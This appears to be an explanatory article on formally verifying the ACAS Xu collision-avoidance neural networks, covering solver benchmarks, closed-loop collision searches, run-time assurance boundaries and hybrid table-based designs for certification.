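|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −1 to 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | x, so at most 1 |
| On | On | 1 to 2 | x − (x − 1) = 1 |
| Off | On | None | – |

The output never exceeds 1, so the property holds. If the limit were 0.8, the second case would produce a counterexample, such as x = 0.9.

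Each of the 300 units in an ACAS Xu network can be on or off, which gives 2^300 possible cases, or about 2 × 10^90. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoided checking most of them by extending the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear problems. The algorithm temporarily allows a unit's input and output to be inconsistent, then repairs them, and splits the unit into its on and off cases only after five repairs. After it had split about a tenth of the units, the remaining bounds were often enough to determine the states of all the others.

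### From days to seconds

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. They proved the score limit for distant, slow intruders on 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours total, and ran out of time on the other four. Two further properties require the network never to report "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. The researchers proved both on all 42 networks they tested, taking an average of 11 minutes per network for the first and 5 minutes for the second.

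The Verification of Neural Networks Competition still uses these properties. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 186 tests with a time limit of 116 seconds each. The table compares the 2017 results for properties 5 to 10, each of which concerns one network, with those of Vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026. Vibecheck's times come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

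| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Vibecheck, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Proved in 5.4 hours | Proved in 5.9 seconds |
| 6 | Proved in 50 hours | Proved in 8.4 seconds |
| 7 | No answer | Refuted in 1.5 seconds |
| 8 | Refuted in 11 hours | Refuted in 1.3 seconds |
| 9 | Proved in 28 hours | Proved in 4.8 seconds |
| 10 | Proved in 5.5 hours | Proved in 4.6 seconds |

The 2026 results number the tests without naming the properties, so the comparison assumes that the last six tests follow the order of properties 5 to 10. This assumption fits all five results known from 2017. Some of the gain comes from newer hardware, including a graphics processor.

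Property 7 forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large, so the refutation means that the network can command a strong turn to avoid an aircraft far above or below. Under Property 8, if the vertical separation is large and the aircraft is already turning weakly to the left, the network should either continue the turn or report "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues found an input for which the network did neither and its output differed from the table. They planned to correct this by retraining.

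Solvers can also be wrong. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools returned at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Kaulen and colleagues also found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. A certification case would therefore have to cover the flight computer's arithmetic.

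The properties may also be wrong. Boniol and colleagues checked them against the tables, and properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 failed for some previous advisories. Katz and colleagues had tested properties 5 and 7 on only one network each, so not every failure contradicts their results. Boniol and colleagues' method also stores only the chosen advisory, so it can't check property 1's limit on scores as originally written. Engineers would still have to decide whether the property or the table describes the right behaviour before a proof could count as evidence of safety.

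### Correct decisions, unsafe flight

Properties like these cover one decision at a time. For example, with an intruder directly ahead, a network could alternate every second between a weak left turn and a weak right turn. It would satisfy the property for intruders directly ahead at every step, because it never outputs "clear of conflict", but the aircraft would stay almost exactly on its original course and hit the intruder.

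A closed-loop analysis includes how the aircraft moves after each decision and what the network then observes. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) ran such an analysis under the generous assumptions that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. They defined a collision as a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet (about 150 m) with no vertical separation.

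The researchers worked backwards from collisions. To make the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. For each group of collision states, their program calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier, and kept only the states in which the networks would have ordered the turn that led to the collision. It repeated this step until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were far enough apart for the encounter to begin.

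The program found collisions within a minute, and they also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed them without rounding. In one, the intruder approached from behind, and the aircraft was already leaving the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different inputs to the network.

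Random simulation would probably have missed some of the collisions that Bak and Tran found with a backward search. In 150 million random encounters at the same altitude, they found about 17 collisions per 1.5 million encounters, all with the aircraft flying at 452 feet per second (ft/s) or less. The backward search found one at 882 ft/s.

Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h). Those speeds are close to the speed of sound, so the proof would cover very few unmanned aircraft. They found another collision at speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft closing at 2,400 ft/s could in principle pass through the danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time.

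Evidence that includes sensing errors and delay is more limited. Bak and Tran describe an earlier analysis of a simpler system, Horizontal CAS, using a method that can allow for sensor error, inexact turns and slow pilot responses. The analysis proved safety for only one pair of speeds, 200 ft/s for the aircraft and 185 ft/s for the intruder, with networks half as wide, and took 227 hours of processor time. In simulations of the ACAS Xu networks with bounded errors in sensing and control, the probability of a near collision was about one in 10,000. Those simulations could not show whether the errors or the networks caused the near collisions, but the collisions with perfect sensors show that the networks can fail by themselves.

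Checking every state on a grid also becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. InnoCube's attitude controller has fewer hidden units than an ACAS Xu network, but it has 39 inputs. Rounding each to only ten values would give 10^39 combinations.

### When the backup must take over

Run-time assurance requires engineers to prove that a trusted monitor will hand control to a trusted backup in time, rather than prove that the learned controller is safe. ECSS's safety cage works on the same principle. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) presents run-time assurance as a way to keep a learned component's unexpected behavior from affecting safety. The method works only if the monitor switches at the right boundary.

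Let B be the set of states from which the backup can keep the aircraft safe for the rest of the encounter. Let R(x) contain every state the aircraft could reach from its present state x before the backup takes effect, whatever the learned controller does. The learned controller may stay in charge only while

R(x) ⊆ B

which means that every state in R(x) also lies in B. It is not enough for x itself to lie in B, because the aircraft may leave B during the delay.

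In a rough example using the speeds from Horizontal CAS, two aircraft fly straight at each other at the same altitude, and the backup makes a strong turn at 3 degrees per second. At 200 ft/s, the aircraft needs about ten seconds to move 500 feet sideways, so the backup must start turning when the intruder is still about 3,800 feet away. If the backup takes five seconds to respond, the aircraft get another 1,925 feet closer, so the monitor must switch at about 5,700 feet. This assumes that the learned controller flies straight during the delay. If it could turn the wrong way, the monitor would have to switch at a greater distance.

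ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) covers such designs in aviation. It describes how to determine safe boundaries and which components a run-time assurance system needs. The complex function need not meet traditional aerospace development standards, but the run-time assurance components must meet the assurance level that a safety assessment sets. The strictest checks therefore apply to the conventional parts, as in ECSS's categories.

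The 2017 edition covered only unmanned aircraft. The current edition applies to aircraft systems more generally, and its keywords include reinforcement learning, which EASA's 2025 proposal leaves out. The practice is voluntary, so a developer still has to convince an aviation authority that the boundary is right.

### Keeping part of the table

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposes a hybrid that uses the networks where they can be shown to agree with the table and falls back on the table's entries elsewhere.

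One way to build such a hybrid is to divide the inputs into small boxes. If the table specifies a strong left turn throughout a box, for example, a solver tries to prove that the network does too. If the proof succeeds, developers can delete the table's entries for that box. If the solver finds a counterexample or runs out of time, they keep the entries. In flight, the software only has to look up which box the aircraft is in, so it doesn't have to detect the network's mistakes.

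This avoids the main weakness of proofs about single decisions. If the hybrid gives the same advisory as the table in every state, it flies the aircraft the same way, even when the sensors are noisy or the intruder turns. Evidence about the table then applies to the hybrid, which also has the table's faults. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* applies a structured safety argument to ACAS Xu, written to fit the industry standard that SAE and EUROCAE are preparing.

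The safety net uses up much of the memory that the networks save. Boniol and colleagues estimate that it raises the memory needed per table from 0.5 MB to at least 65 MB, even with one input held fixed. They propose a conventional alternative, a binary decision diagram, which reaches each advisory through a series of yes-or-no questions and stores identical branches only once. The diagram reproduces every advisory exactly, needs 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, and was faster on average than the networks on a desktop computer.

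For encounters with one intruder, this makes the case for a learned component rather weak and supports ECSS's advice to try the simplest adequate method first. The diagram can't yet handle several intruders, because ACAS Xu then has to combine the scores for each intruder, and the diagram stores only the final advisory. The networks output scores, so they may still be useful in those encounters.

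### If the aircraft or the traffic changes

A proof about a single decision still holds when the environment changes. If a network never reports "clear of conflict" for any intruder within certain input bounds, this remains true however the traffic changes, because it depends only on the network's weights and those bounds. But new aircraft may fly faster than the bounds allow, and the proof does not cover them. Retraining the network also invalidates the proof, although a solver can now repeat it quickly.

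A closed-loop proof is easier to invalidate because it also depends on how the aircraft move. Bak and Tran's proof for fast aircraft assumes that the intruder flies straight, so it does not apply to one that turns. The hybrid would still match the table then, but the table's scores may no longer be the best ones because they also came from a model of how aircraft behave.

The switching boundary has the same weakness. Suppose engineers set it at 5,700 feet for intruders flying at 185 ft/s, and one arrives at 400 ft/s. The monitor switches to the backup, but after the five-second delay the aircraft are only about 2,700 feet apart, and despite the strong turn they pass within about 110 feet of each other. The monitor and the backup both work correctly, but the aircraft is already outside B when the backup takes over.

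Engineers could set the boundary for the worst case, an intruder at 1,200 ft/s, which is the highest speed in the networks' operating range. The boundary would then lie at almost 21,000 feet, and the backup would take over in many encounters with slow aircraft that the learned controller could have handled. ECSS warns against overly tight cages of this kind.

The monitor could instead adjust the boundary to each intruder's measured speed, but every 100 ft/s of error in that measurement would move the boundary by about 1,500 feet. The boundary also depends on how fast the monitor's own aircraft can turn. If ice or damage halved the turning rate, the boundary for the slow intruder would move from 5,700 to about 7,300 feet, and the monitor could adjust for this only if the aircraft measured its turning rate in flight.
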